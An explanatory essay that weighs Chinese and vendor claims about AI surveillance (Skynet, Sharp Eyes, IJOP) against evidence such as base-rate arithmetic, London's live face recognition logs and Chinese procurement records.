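# Judging whether state claims about AI surveillance are real or exaggerated

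## What do states and vendors claim, and why might they exaggerate?

AI surveillance means watching people with software that learns from data. The software recognises faces in video, links a person's phone, train, hotel and bank records, and picks out people whom the authorities expect to cause trouble. Police forces buy it in democracies as well as dictatorships. China has built the largest system, and most of the public evidence concerns China. Iran has also installed street cameras to detect women who break its dress code, and in 2019 Moscow police used the city's metro cameras to identify a lone protester. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes both cases.

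Officials and vendors describe AI surveillance systems with great confidence, but outsiders can seldom inspect them. Anyone who wants to know what a police force can actually do has to start with claims made by people who benefit from being believed.

### The Skynet and Sharp Eyes claims

Skynet is a nationwide network of police video cameras that two Chinese ministries launched in 2005. In March 2018 *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, said its face recognition was 99.8 percent accurate at any angle and in any light. The newspaper also said the system compared faces with a database of criminal suspects at large three billion times a second, enough to check everyone in China within one second. A blog post, nonews2read's *China Deploys "SkyNet" Facial Recognition, Can Compare 3 Billion Faces Per Second* (2018), quotes the passage, along with reports that the system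 had reached 16 provinces, cities and autonomous regions and had helped police catch more than 2,000 fugitives in two years. Asia Times, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the lead developer, Yuan Peijiang, said Skynet needed only two seconds to scan everyone on the planet.

Sharp Eyes, a later programme, extends camera coverage to the countryside. China Daily's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015) reports that China's economic planning agency and eight other departments issued a guideline in May 2015 that called for cameras to cover key public areas by 2020 and for authorities to share the footage. The Asia Society's online magazine, ChinaFile, gives the target as 100 percent of "key public spaces". A party commission that oversees the police later promised rural areas "full coverage, network sharing, real time availability, and full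 control", according to Chinascope.

The model was Pingyi, a county in Shandong province with a million people and, by state media's count, about 300 police officers. According to an article on the website of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the county government began installing cameras in 2013 and had more than 28,500 by 2016. Residents could watch the footage through a box on their television and press a button to summon police. The article found no public confirmation that China had met the 2020 target, though reports suggested it had come very close. The target is also easier to meet than it sounds, because officials decide which spaces are "key".

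### The terms behind the claims

Recognising a face gets harder as the number of candidates grows. At a passport gate, a machine compares the traveller with only the photograph in their passport. A one-to-many search compares a face with every face in a database and returns those that resemble it. Each added face is another stranger who might look similar enough to be returned.

The claim that Skynet can scan everyone in China in one second describes a one-to-many search for a single person. The database in *People's Daily* held suspects at large, and the claim about the whole population came from arithmetic. At three billion comparisons a second, a computer can compare one face with 1.4 billion others about twice. Even if the police held every Chinese face in the system, at that speed it could check only about two passers-by a second, for a network to which state media attributed 20 million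 cameras. With a list of 25 million people, it could check about 120 a second. More machines would raise both numbers.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, had meanwhile set a lower goal. *China to build giant facial recognition database* (Chen, October 2017) reported on a project, begun in 2015, to match any citizen's face to an ID photo within three seconds and with about 90 percent accuracy. Some researchers could not say when the ministry would finish it, given the limits of the technology and the size of the population. Old ID photos are harder to match than good pictures of suspects, which may account for some of the gap between 90 and 99.8 percent. Still, it is hard to see why the ministry would be working towards 90 percent for the whole population if Skynet had already achieved 99.8.

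A watchlist is the list of people whom police want a system to recognise and report. In *Inside China's Dystopian Dreams* (Mozur, 2018), a New York Times report, an anonymous technology executive who worked closely with the government put China's national list at 20 to 30 million people, including suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and political activists. The executive thought that was too many for the face recognition of 2018. Some systems also have a "red list" of people whom the software must ignore. A procurement document from Guangdong province reserved it for government officials.

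Face recognition software produces a similarity score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more people on the watchlist but also stops more strangers who resemble them (false positives). Raising it reduces false positives but misses more people on the list (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that engineering cannot remove it. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the threshold and the length of the list, and even a system that is 99.8 percent accurate can produce a great many wrong matches across a whole population.

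The 99.8 percent figure also predates 2018. The Register's *China is now 99.8% sure you're you* (2014) reported that a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences had scored 99.8 percent, beating a record of 97.6 percent on a standard that the article attributes to Carnegie Mellon University. The matching figures prove nothing by themselves, but they suggest one way a laboratory score could come to be used to describe street cameras.

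A data fusion platform is software that joins records from cameras, phones, travel, hotels and police files into one profile per person. *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (Peterson, 2020) describes two Chinese examples. Police Cloud, which the ministry launched in 2015, links a person's ID card to hotel stays, medical history, delivery records and supermarket memberships. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, serves the police of Xinjiang, the north-western home of the Uyghur minority, and alerts officers to people who use WhatsApp or "too much" electricity. More recently, *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) reported that a researcher known as NetAskari had found an unsecured demonstration version of a police dashboard from Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. It was full of real data, including a visitor's train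 carriage and seat number and photographs from the ticket gates of ski resorts.

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast who will offend or protest, or where. In 2022 police in Tianjin bought software from Hikvision, a large camera maker, that scores petitioners (people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities) on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. Much of what vendors sell as prediction is simpler. Software that police in Nanning bought in 2020 could detect when more than three listed people checked into the same hotel or nearby hotels, a rule that an officer could have written by hand. *An Invisible Cage* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022) describes both purchases, based on procurement documents, and calls the new technologies "largely unproven". Even in the Tianjin document, machine learning was a later step, when the police would use the data to train models.

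### Eight stages at which a claim can fail

A surveillance system goes through eight stages from announcement to effect. A government announces the system, tenders for it by publishing a call for bids, buys it, installs it and connects it to the databases it needs. The system then has to be accurate, officers have to use it, and the use has to be effective, meaning it changes what happens. A claim can be true of one stage and give no evidence about the next.

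Company statements, like official ones, are spread across the stages. *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (Barrett, 2018) reported that more than 40 municipal police forces had bought systems from SenseTime, then the world's most valuable AI startup. An executive of Eyecool, a smaller firm, said at a conference that the company handed Skynet two million facial images a day. According to *Sieren's China* (Sieren, 2018), police in the central Chinese city of Zhengzhou credited face recognition glasses with the arrest of seven wanted people.

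| Claim | Stage it concerns | What it leaves open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras will cover all key public areas by 2020 | Announced | Whether anyone built the system as planned | China Daily |
| Harbin wants software that judges from bank, location and social data whether a person is a terrorist | Tendered | Whether any company could supply it | CSET |
| More than 40 police forces bought from SenseTime | Bought | Whether the systems run every day | Barrett |
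| Pingyi has more than 28,500 cameras | Installed | How many recognise faces, and who watches | CSET |
| Eyecool sends Skynet two million face images a day | Connected | What police do with the images | Mozur |
| Skynet is 99.8 percent accurate | Accurate | On which test, at which threshold, against how long a list | nonews2read |
| Officers with glasses caught seven wanted people | Used by officers | How many travellers they stopped for nothing | Sieren |
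| Skynet caught more than 2,000 fugitives | Effective | How many police would have caught anyway | Asia Times |

The arrest figures in the last row matter most and are the weakest. In one version, Skynet's 2,000 arrests took place over two years. Asia Times, relaying Xinhua, put them in a single unnamed province over one year. SenseTime, according to Barrett, said its technology had helped Guangzhou police identify more than 2,000 suspects within about a year of its deployment, arrest more than 800 people and solve close to 100 cases. If SenseTime's product and the national network both worked as advertised, Guangzhou alone would have accounted for a surprising share of the country's success. None of these figures comes with the number of alerts produced, so nobody can work out how often the systems were wrong.

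Large programmes seem to struggle to connect their cameras. Peterson wrote in 2020 that Sharp Eyes had mostly managed to set up its neighbourhood grids, the small units into which officials divide a town, but that its video was still held in separate systems. Camera counts also differ. State media gave Skynet 20 million cameras, while Chen's *How tensions with the West are putting the future of China's Skynet* gave it 170 million for 2017, a number that probably includes privately owned cameras.

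Demonstrations are better evidence than statistics that a surveillance system works. Chinese police once photographed John Sudworth, a BBC journalist, let him try to evade them in a city, and found him in seven minutes. A student in Hunan province who tried the same thing with a ten-minute head start lasted a little over five minutes. The South China Morning Post's *"Skynet", China's massive video surveillance network* describes both cases. They are good evidence that the cameras in those places were installed, connected and accurate enough to find one person from a fresh photograph with officers standing by, but weak evidence about how well the system detects people the police aren't already looking for.

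### Zhengzhou and Xiangyang

Mozur's 2018 report is useful because it examines how two showpieces worked in practice. One was the glasses that Zhengzhou police had shown to state media at a high-speed rail station. Photographs of a policewoman wearing them were published around the world, but the glasses worked only if the target stood still for several seconds. Officers mostly used them to check travellers for fake identity papers, which fits the official tally Sieren gives of 35 people with false papers and seven wanted suspects.

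The best-known success at the station was catching a heroin smuggler. The short version is that an officer wearing the glasses spotted him. But Shan Jun, the deputy chief of the station police, told Mozur that police were already questioning the man when they brought out the glasses. They told him his answers didn't matter because the glasses could give them all the information they needed. The man, who had swallowed 60 small packs of heroin, confessed. "We didn't even use any interrogation techniques," Shan said.

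In Xiangyang, police put cameras and a large outdoor screen at a dangerous crossing to display the faces, names and ID numbers of jaywalkers. A spokeswoman said people enjoyed seeing themselves until propaganda outlets explained that it was a punishment. The screen often showed jaywalkers from weeks before, though it looked automatic and immediate. The delay was still five or six days after the authorities had worked on it, and officials told Mozur that people sorted through the images and matched them to identities by hand. Jaywalking fell, but the crossing also had volunteer guards, so the screen may not be the only reason.

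Mozur found that the systems behind these scenes were patchy. Police had not yet digitised many files, and others were in spreadsheets that did not match. Equipment installed at one crossing might be missing a block away. Eyecool's chief technology officer, Shen Xinyang, told the same industry conference that AI was "a very insignificant portion" of the public security market and that most equipment in use was "nonintelligent". Mozur concluded that the authorities "regularly state, and overstate, their capabilities". He did not dismiss every claim, though, as the New York Times had seen intrusive software in use in western China that mapped Uyghurs' relations with friends and family. His observations are strong evidence against claims made in 2018, but much weaker evidence against claims that Chinese police make in 2026, with better software and more cameras.

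### Why overstate

Deterrence is the most obvious motive for exaggeration, because police who convince people that they are always being watched need to do less actual surveillance. The China Story's *AI Dreams and Authoritarian Nightmares* explains that the name Skynet comes from an idiom about the inescapability of justice, "heaven's net is wide, but nothing escapes it". It also suggests that the government benefits when citizens see AI as precise and objective, because they can then trust it to harm only those who deserve it. State media accordingly favor stories in which cameras pick wanted men out of a crowd. *People's Daily*, for example, covered a series of arrests at concerts by the pop star Jackie Cheung and included some of his lyrics in the coverage.

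Companies may exaggerate to win sales and investors. In December 2017 the chief executive of Yitu, a Shanghai firm, said that its machines could easily recognise a person among at least two billion, according to Biometric Update. When Yitu came top in a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of its scientists spoke of near error-free recognition on a scale of ten million samples, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition*. That is impressive, but the scale is 200 times smaller than the chief executive claimed. Megvii, a rival, took a product named "SKYNET" onto a television show, where it could pick one person out of an audience of 500, according to the company's own Face++ site. Mozur lists $620 million for SenseTime, $460 million for Megvii and $200 million for Yitu, all raised within a short period around that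 time.

Vendors have since moved from claims about recognising faces to claims about reading minds. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a Beijing police equipment fair in June 2026 said their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". Three months later, *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) described a fair in Jiangsu province with AI lie detection and a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife. Police suppliers there reported exports to more than 20 countries. Sales claims at trade fairs are about the weakest evidence there is on whether a machine can read motives.

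Lower-level officials have superiors to please, which can distort their reports in either direction. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local authorities may suppress alerts and underreport incidents when leaders demand stability, and may inflate the threat to look busy when leaders demand vigilance. Vendors add to the error by overstating how reliable their products are. Mozur and colleagues found that police supervisors judge officers on how promptly they respond to automated alarms, so officers have a reason to respond but nobody has much reason to check whether the alarms were right.

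Large surveillance budgets also give officials a reason to exaggerate. ChinaFile analysed more than 76,000 procurement notices, and CSET's account highlights the city of Zhoukou, which in 2018 spent as much on surveillance as on education and more than twice as much as on environmental protection. An official who has signed contracts on that scale will be reluctant to report that the cameras do not share data.

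A claim from someone with a motive to exaggerate may be true, but it is less informative because the speaker would have made it either way. Claims that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. Shen, for example, was selling AI when he called it an insignificant part of the market. Peterson cites a Megvii vice president who said that the company's technology could not run around the clock and would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces at a time. The technology has doubtless improved since, but these remarks are better evidence about the Skynet claim than several newspaper reports repeating the 99.8 percent figure.

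### The panopticon bluff

Anastasopoulos, who teaches public administration at the University of Georgia, and Lian, a researcher at Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, call the kind of power seen in Zhengzhou the "panopticon bluff". The panopticon was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century idea for a round prison in which a single guard could observe any inmate at any moment, so that inmates would behave because they believed the guard might be looking.

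Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI is weak at predicting who will oppose a government. Real opponents are rare, so a system that scans everyone will raise many more false alarms than true ones, and people change their habits once they learn what the police look for. Governments and companies still advertise AI as all-knowing. Citizens who believe them censor themselves even where nobody is monitoring, which gives the regime a "dictator's dividend" of obedience well beyond what its equipment could enforce. But the risk to the regime also grows. When people feign loyalty, their rulers don't know how much discontent there is, and each new boast makes exposure more politically damaging. Once citizens have seen the system fail, and know that others have seen it too, their fear can quickly turn into anger. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore advise democracy activists to publicise the failures.

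They accept that AI strengthens authoritarian rule in some settings. It can identify known individuals in controlled places, filter predictable content and sort leads for human officers. But they think it is bad at finding the few people who might become dangerous among millions of ordinary ones.

Anastasopoulos and Lian explain how the bluff works more convincingly than they show that it collapses. One of their cases is Henan province in 2022, where officials reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. That scandal exposed the abuse of a system that did what officials wanted, so it did not show that the system failed to work. Iran is a better example, because women there went on defying the dress code in front of the cameras, and the cameras did not keep crowds off the streets in January 2026. Even so, the regime survived, by Anastasopoulos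 and Lian's own account through extreme violence. In China, the government controls the news media, so what a foreign reporter learns about a crossing in Xiangyang may never become common knowledge in the next city.

A more basic objection is that a state has a real capability if it can make people obey, even when they do so because of a false belief. The smuggler confessed, and pedestrians in Xiangyang changed their behaviour. Noam Yuchtman, an economist at the London School of Economics who has studied surveillance in China, told Mozur and colleagues that the authorities may count an inaccurate system as a success because of the threat it poses. Where there is no real political accountability, he said, a system that frequently sends police officers to people's doors "can work pretty well" at discouraging unrest.

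Some of the fear is also justified. Zhang Yuqiao, 74, has spent most of his adult life seeking compensation for the torture of his parents in the Cultural Revolution. He used to reach Beijing by avoiding the main highways. In January 2022 he had to switch off his phone, pay in cash, buy train tickets to the wrong destination and hire private drivers. Whenever he turns off his phone, he says, officers come to his house to check that he has not left. The visits and the harder journeys affect him whether or not the software in Tianjin can forecast his trips.

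However, the two capabilities have different limits, and having one doesn't imply having the other. Police can't rely on fear of cameras to find a fugitive who isn't afraid of them, or to learn of a protest among people who have stopped caring about being watched. A drop in jaywalking is evidence that residents believe the cameras work, but not that the cameras can identify people.

### Why say less

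Governments and companies sometimes have good reason to play a system down. Police boast that surveillance exists but keep quiet about how it works, since a target who knew the details could avoid it. The Tianjin software has a feature for petitioners with "a certain awareness of anti-reconnaissance", people who change vehicles to lose their pursuers. When Mozur and colleagues faxed questions to the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing and to six local departments, nobody replied. Local governments have also sometimes deleted tenders after publishing them.

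Foreign sanctions can give companies a reason to play down capabilities that they advertise to police at home. Skynet relied on Western components, and by 2018 American lawmakers were calling for sanctions on firms that supplied the Xinjiang programme, as Chen reported. The United States later imposed restrictions on Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii. Megvii's founder told Chinese state media in 2017 that with its technology "the bad guys have nowhere to hide", and an internal presentation described software to "dig out ordinary people who seem innocent". By 2022 a spokesman was telling the New York Times that the company was not concerned with monitoring any particular group or individual. The presentation is stronger evidence of what Megvii wanted to sell than the public statements, because the company did not write it for outsiders.

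Police can also benefit from understating a system's power to the public at home. In November 2026 the Hong Kong police switched on face recognition across SmartView, the city's street camera network. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the police called the AI features only investigative tools, and said that officers would review whatever the system flagged and that the force would keep personal data for no more than six months. The police did not mention billions of comparisons, so a reader who had learned from Skynet to look only for boasts could easily have missed that the city's street cameras could now recognise faces.

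## What does a claimed accuracy figure mean when a whole population is scanned?

The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on what the tester counted. *People's Daily* gave Skynet's accuracy as 99.8 percent but did not say 99.8 percent of what. If the system made errors on 0.2 percent of the people it scanned, one pass over 1.3 billion people would produce 2.6 million errors, or 1,300 for each of the 2,000 fugitives whom state media said it had caught.

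The figure could also describe a different task. The software may have judged correctly, for 998 of 1,000 pairs of photographs, whether both showed the same person. Passport gates do this, and the task gets no harder as a population grows. The software may instead have picked the right face out of a database in 998 of 1,000 searches, a result that depends heavily on the size of the database. Or 998 of every 1,000 alerts may have been correct, which would be an excellent result on a street. Each of these figures would also change with the threshold.

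### Rare targets

The base rate is the share of people scanned who are what the system is looking for. When it is very low, even a good system produces mostly wrong alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a 99 percent accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. Suppose this means that the system flags 99 percent of the real threats (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity). It will flag nine or ten of the threats, along with 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000. An officer who follows up an alert has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding a real threat.

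If 1,000 of the million people were threats, the same software would flag 990 of them and 9,990 innocent people, so about one alert in eleven would be correct.

A system can also have high per-person accuracy without detecting anyone. A broken camera that never raised an alert would be right about 999,990 of the million people, an accuracy of 99.999 percent.

In a recent trial in London railway stations, British Transport Police used live face recognition, in which cameras compare people with a watchlist as they walk past. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the force scanned more than 500,000 faces, at a cost of about £320,000, and got one false match and no arrests. The false match was the only alert in 18 deployments, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026). The system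 was 99.9998 percent accurate per face scanned, but its only alert was wrong. Carter quotes Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, as saying that "success for the police trying to catch people means people being caught." The force extended the trial to London Underground stations.

### Long watchlists

In a one-to-many search, each extra face on the list is another chance of a mistake. Let f be the false match rate, the probability that software comparing two different people gives them a score above the threshold. One comparison avoids a mistake with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, N of them all avoid a mistake with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that an innocent passer-by matches at least one person on a list of N is therefore:

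1 − (1 − f)^N

When f × N is small, the result is very nearly f × N, so doubling the list doubles the false alerts.

The technology executive who spoke to Mozur put China's national watchlist at 20 to 30 million people. Even with an f of one in a million, an innocent traveller checked against that list would match 20 to 30 strangers on average, and the chance of matching nobody would be at most about one in 500 million. Everyone who walked through the station would set off an alert, so the executive had good reason in 2018 to call the list too long for the technology.

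Today's software is far better. London's Metropolitan Police publishes a log of every live face recognition deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Its entries from 6 January to 16 October total about 4.65 million faces and 17 confirmed false alerts, or about one per 270,000 faces, with watchlists of about 18,000 people. Dividing that rate by the watchlist length gives an f of about two in ten billion.

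The table shows how many of 100,000 innocent passers-by would match somebody else on lists of different lengths.

| Length of list | f = one in a million | f = two in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (longest in the London trials of 2018–19) | 240 | 0.05 |
| 18,000 (London in 2026) | 1,800 | 0.4 |
| 20 to 30 million (China's national watchlist) | 100,000 | 400 to 600 |
| 1.4 billion (everyone in China) | 100,000 | 24,000 |

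With London's f, a Chinese station with 100,000 passengers a day would have 400 to 600 false alerts a day from the national list. The correct alerts would be a bigger problem. A list of 25 million covers nearly 2 percent of the population, so if listed people travelled as often as everyone else, about 1,800 of them would pass through the station each day. Long before false alerts overwhelmed them, police would have to choose which listed people to stop.

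The bottom row is relevant to the claim that China can identify anyone. A search of the whole population would return at least one stranger about a quarter of the time, normally alongside the right person. That would be acceptable to a detective with one clear photograph of a protester. Identifying almost any citizen from a good picture is therefore much more plausible than it was in 2018.

These estimates probably make a Chinese system look more accurate than it would be. London police choose where to put their cameras and search mostly for people they have photographed in custody, while a Chinese search of everyone would rely on ID photos, some of them old. Real comparisons are also not independent, because relatives look alike. The London log counts about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, f would be four times higher, and the national list would produce about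 2,000 false alerts per 100,000 people. Laboratory tests also measure f, but mostly on clearer pictures than a street camera takes.

### Why speed is not accuracy

The claim that Skynet makes three billion comparisons a second describes its computing speed. Software produces a similarity score for any two images, and it can score blurred faces as quickly as sharp ones. At an f of one in a million, three billion comparisons a second would produce 3,000 false matches every second. At London's f, the same speed would produce about 50,000 false matches a day. Adding computers increases the number of wrong matches along with the right ones.

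In the project Chen described, the Ministry of Public Security set separate goals of three seconds for speed and about 90 percent for accuracy. If one search in ten fails, a system covering 1.3 billion people would quickly return wrong or useless answers for 130 million of them.

### The London trials of 2016 to 2019

The Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray, two University of Essex researchers, watched the last six tests from the control rooms, and their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) describes what happened to every alert. The watchlists held between 306 and 2,401 people. Officers looked at each match on a screen and, if they judged it credible, sent colleagues to stop the person.

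The system raised 46 alerts, of which Fussey and Murray could analyse 42. Officers rejected 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four of them, usually in a crowd, and checked the identities of the remaining 22. The system had correctly identified eight of those 22 and misidentified the other 14.

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81 percent inaccurate and that the force had attacked the findings. Part of the wider dispute was over what to divide the errors by. Campaigners used the number of alerts, while some evaluators wanted to use the number of faces scanned, which gives a far lower rate. Fussey and Murray did not give the total number of faces scanned but noted that such cameras scan many thousands an hour, so the last row of this table assumes 30,000 across the six tests.

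| Question | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the people stopped were the wrong person? | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| How many alerts did officers reject on sight? | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| How many alerts did nobody confirm as correct? | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| How many faces set off an alert that nobody confirmed? | 34 of 30,000 (assumed) | 0.1% |

All four rates can be true at once. The rate per face scanned measures how likely the system is to pick out a passer-by by mistake, while the rate per alert measures how likely it is that the person in front of an officer is the one on the list. Police have an obvious reason to prefer the rate per face, and they can lower it by parking the van on a busier street, without making the system more accurate.

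The 81 percent figure also has a weakness, because nobody checked the identities of the 20 people whom officers rejected or lost. Fussey and Murray say only that eight matches were verifiably correct. If all 20 unchecked matches were also correct, the system was wrong a third of the time. The true error rate is probably closer to 81 percent, since some mismatches, such as a difference in age or sex, are obvious on a screen. But the evidence doesn't establish Thompson's statement that four out of five people flagged were innocent.

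The trials also exposed two problems that better software does not solve. First, officers were poor at catching false matches. They judged 26 matches credible, and at least 14 of those were wrong. Second, a match can be correct while the watchlist is out of date. Officers built each list by copying records by hand from several databases, and they sometimes stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with.

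### London's newer figures

The results have since improved greatly. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true and led to 962 arrests. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the ten false alerts came from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003 percent. They were also only about 0.5 percent of all alerts, so the system now does well by either measure. In the 2026 log, the share of alerts that were false is about 0.6 percent, or 17 of roughly 2,880. South East Londoner, a local news site, calculated from police records that this share fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025.

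The Notting Hill Carnival shows the change. In 2017, a list of only 528 people produced 96 alerts there, according to Fussey and Murray, which seems too many for all of them to be real. On 30 and 31 August 2026, the carnival weekend, police in the surrounding streets scanned about 290,000 faces against a list of some 18,700. They logged 221 alerts, one confirmed false alert and 129 arrests. About a third of the alerts led to no action, so even a correct alert often achieves little.

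The police compile these figures themselves and want to expand the programme. But the log gives the date, street, threshold, list length and outcome of each deployment, so lawyers and journalists can check it against arrests and court cases. Nothing published about Skynet is nearly as detailed. Although the 2019 figures are good evidence about the system used that year, they are poor evidence of what police can do now, in London or anywhere else.

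The log does not show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. Police set the threshold at 0.64 for every deployment in 2026, and a high threshold reduces false alerts but also misses more wanted people. In the early trials, the force kept a "blue list" of officers and technical staff who could walk past the cameras, which is a sensible way to measure misses.

False alerts can also do considerable harm to the people they flag. South East Londoner describes a man whom officers held for 30 minutes and threatened with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Eight of the ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. The force said this racial disparity was not statistically significant, and ten cases are too few to settle the matter.

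An error rate that sounds low can still allow many false alerts when a large population is scanned. In November 2025 the British government tested live face recognition on travellers at the Welsh port of Holyhead, with a target "false alert rate" of 0.1 percent, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The test produced no false alerts among about 7,500 faces. If the target refers to faces scanned, as the rate in the London log does, it would have allowed the Metropolitan Police 4,650 false alerts in 2026, which is more than all the alerts, right and wrong, that the force received.

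### The "autocrat's calibration dilemma"

Anastasopoulos and Lian build their case against AI repression on the base-rate problem. A government that punishes innocent people builds up grievances and teaches others that obedience does not keep them safe, while the real opponents it misses can organise unseen. Automation makes this trade-off harder. Software that acts alone applies its small error rates to a whole country, but if a human must check each alert, the alerts pile up and the government loses the speed that made AI attractive.

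They argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma, because dissent will stay rare, officials and vendors will keep distorting the data, and a model trained on last month's behaviour goes out of date as people adapt. They say this leads to "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen it. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy, which Beijing largely abandoned in December 2022 after protests in several cities.

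The covid example is weaker than the arithmetic. Protesters objected to the lockdowns themselves, which a different threshold would not have made popular, and the economy was pushing Beijing in the same direction. The arithmetic is sound for a system that is 99 percent accurate, but better systems need not fail. In the example of ten threats among a million people, half the alerts will be right if the system catches all ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000. London's cameras wrongly flag about one in 270,000. Wanted people are rare in London too, with roughly one alert for every 1,600 faces, yet more than 99 percent of the alerts are right.

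The argument depends on whether software can predict dissent nearly as accurately as it now recognises faces. There are good reasons to doubt that it can. Faces change slowly, and police can find out whether a match was right by checking the person's identity. An unknown dissident is not on any list, so software has to infer intention from behaviour such as switching off a phone or buying a ticket to Beijing. Many harmless people do these things, and a careful opponent will avoid them. If the police detain someone before a protest, nobody can find out whether that person would have gone. No police force is known to have published anything like the London log for a system that predicts dissent.

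The dilemma is much weaker when the police already know whom they want. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this, and call the difference between the two tasks one of kind rather than degree. Some Chinese alerts rely on an exact match of ID numbers and involve no similarity score. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *China*, a 2020 survey of published sources, describes a database of more than two million registered drug users. When one of them uses a national ID number to buy a train ticket, for example, the system alerts the police, who can intercept the traveller and demand a urine test.

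But a long list produces another kind of false positive, even when every alert correctly identifies the traveller. The Chinese police track "key individuals", a label that covers foreigners, petitioners and religious believers as well as paroled criminals. Most of these people will do nothing that the state fears, so listing a whole category of them has much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

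Combining several sensors can also cut false alerts sharply. Suppose each signal is independent and 99 percent accurate, and the system raises an alert only when every signal flags the same person. Among the million people with ten threats, two signals would produce about 100 false alerts and three would produce about one, while still catching nine or ten of the threats. Chinese police have some of the means to do this. Equipment at the gate of one apartment complex in Zhengzhou matched 3,000 phones to faces in four days, and since December 2019 China has required people registering for mobile services to have their faces scanned.

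In practice the gain is smaller because the signals share errors. If the records link a phone to the wrong person, every system that relies on them will repeat the mistake. A rule that requires a phone signal will also miss anyone who leaves the phone at home. When a face, a phone and an ID card agree, they establish who someone is, but that doesn't help determine whether the person plans to protest.

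The dilemma also assumes that the government minds punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, police detained some of the people IJOP flagged and sent them to political education camps, and a government willing to do that can set the threshold very low. It might accept even the 10,000 false alerts in the basic example, since scanning has narrowed a million people to 10,000, and the police can visit, question or detain all of them.

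The number of officers still limits what such a government can do. Xinjiang, for example, needed far more than software to act on its alerts. Pingyi, the model county for Sharp Eyes, had a million people and about 300 police officers, so each officer would have 33 alerts to follow up. They could manage that once, before an important party meeting, but not every day.

A low threshold also doesn't reveal people who have given the system no reason to suspect them. During the protests of November 2022, many people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for a filter to detect. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that a surveillance system tuned to identify individuals struggled to contain a mass response. The authorities detained some participants afterwards, when they were no longer looking for unknown people.

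## What can procurement records show?

Chinese police publish no log of alerts, so outsiders cannot work out their error rates as they can for London. But Chinese officials publish much of what they want to buy, often with the price and the name of the company that won the work. A tender is better evidence than a newspaper interview, because companies have to price the job and then do it, and a police bureau gains little by asking for equipment it doesn't want. However, tenders only record purchasing, so they don't show how well the equipment works.

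### From notice to award

Tenders from local governments and Communist Party offices appear on the website of the Chinese Government Procurement Network, where the oldest notices date from 2001. ChinaFile explains that a middleman company runs the bidding for the office that wants the cameras, and writes and posts the documents. The company first posts a procurement notice, a public call for bids that normally describes the equipment, the planned spending, the deadline and how to bid. If the terms change, it posts a modification. At the end it should post an award notice naming the winner.

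A call for bids is evidence that officials want something, and an award is evidence that a supplier has promised to provide it. CSET has used both kinds of record to study the Chinese army's AI purchases. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of the army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 as a guide to its priorities and ambitions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* uses 2,857 award notices from the same two years to identify the suppliers, which numbered 1,560 organisations.

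The richest material is in the attachments, which can run to hundreds of pages. They include contract templates, bidding rules, technical specifications and sometimes a feasibility study, in which planners make the case for the project. One example is ChinaFile's *Xinjiang Shawan County Smart (Safe) Project Feasibility Study*, which police in Shawan, a county of about 200,000 people in northern Xinjiang, attached to a notice in 2017. The roughly 200-page study warns of "Western hostile forces", counts the county's existing cameras and lists the kinds of people police want to track, including the long-term unemployed. It divides the county into circles, blocks, grids, lines and spots, with a checkpoint every three kilometres along highways in the main urban areas. It also suggests saving money by hanging street lights on the camera posts and selling advertising on screens. Cost-saving details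 like these would do little to frighten dissidents, so they are good evidence that the planners meant to build the system.

Specifications are weaker evidence because they show what police asked for, not what they received. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* reports that the Shawan system was supposed to match a face against 300,000 targeted people, enough to include every resident of the county, in 0.8 seconds. That requirement concerns speed, not accuracy. Police in Luchuan, a county in Guangxi, asked for software that could recognize people wearing wigs and fake moustaches, but that doesn't mean anyone could sell it to them.

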